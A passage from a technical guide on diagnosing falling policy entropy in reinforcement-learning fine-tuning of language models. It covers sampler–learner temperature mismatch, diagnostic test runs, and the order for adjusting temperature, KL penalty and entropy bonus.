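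If the fixed-text entropy is falling too, the next step is to compare the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens with the learner's entropy. If the first is clearly lower, the learner is probably not applying T = 0.7, and with masking, the sign law then predicts falling entropy. To confirm this, one can start two short runs from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and seeds, and divide the learner's logits by 0.7 in only one of them. Wang and colleagues saw the difference within 10 to 15 steps. If entropy levels off in the corrected run, drift was the main cause. If it falls just as fast in both, the reward signal is the more likely explanation.

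If the learner is hard to change, another test is to add a small constant to every advantage. With one update per batch, this should barely affect entropy when the sampler and learner match. If they don't match, it should change the entropy slope, as it did in Wang and colleagues' runs with truncated sampling.

Without these tests, the cause of the drift can easily be misdiagnosed. Raising T from 0.7 to 1.0 would stop the drift because the temperatures would then match, but the run would appear to have needed more exploration. Raising T further to 1.2 would reverse the drift and make entropy climb. An entropy bonus might hold entropy up while the drift continued, and an adaptive controller would hide the problem further by raising α as needed. A KL penalty could also hide it by pulling the policy back towards the reference.

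If the temperatures do match, the three settings leave different traces:

| Change | At the step of the change | Over later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raise T in sampler and learner | Logged entropy jumps; entropy at temperature one on fixed text stays the same | Rollouts are more varied for a while, but entropy can fall again |
| Raise α | No jump | Entropy falls more slowly or rises, and may explode |
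| Raise β | No jump | The policy moves towards the reference, whose entropy may be higher or lower |

A fall in entropy gives little reason to change the settings if sampled validation accuracy is rising, pass@k is not falling, and hard prompts still produce both successes and failures. A related TRL metric, `frac_reward_zero_std`, is the fraction of samples from groups whose rewards are all equal.

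If the fall in entropy is harmful, a sensible order is to change T, then β, then α, one at a time from the same checkpoint. A matched increase in T is easy to reverse and adds no term to the objective. The learning rate should rise with T to keep the step size comparable. Before trying β, one can measure the reference model's entropy on the fixed responses, which takes a single pass and no training. A reference at 0.50 nats could raise the entropy of a policy at 0.20, while one at 0.06 would lower it. The entropy weight α comes last because harmless and ruinous values have been close together in experiments. A trial might start at 0.001 and stop if entropy and response length begin to rise together.
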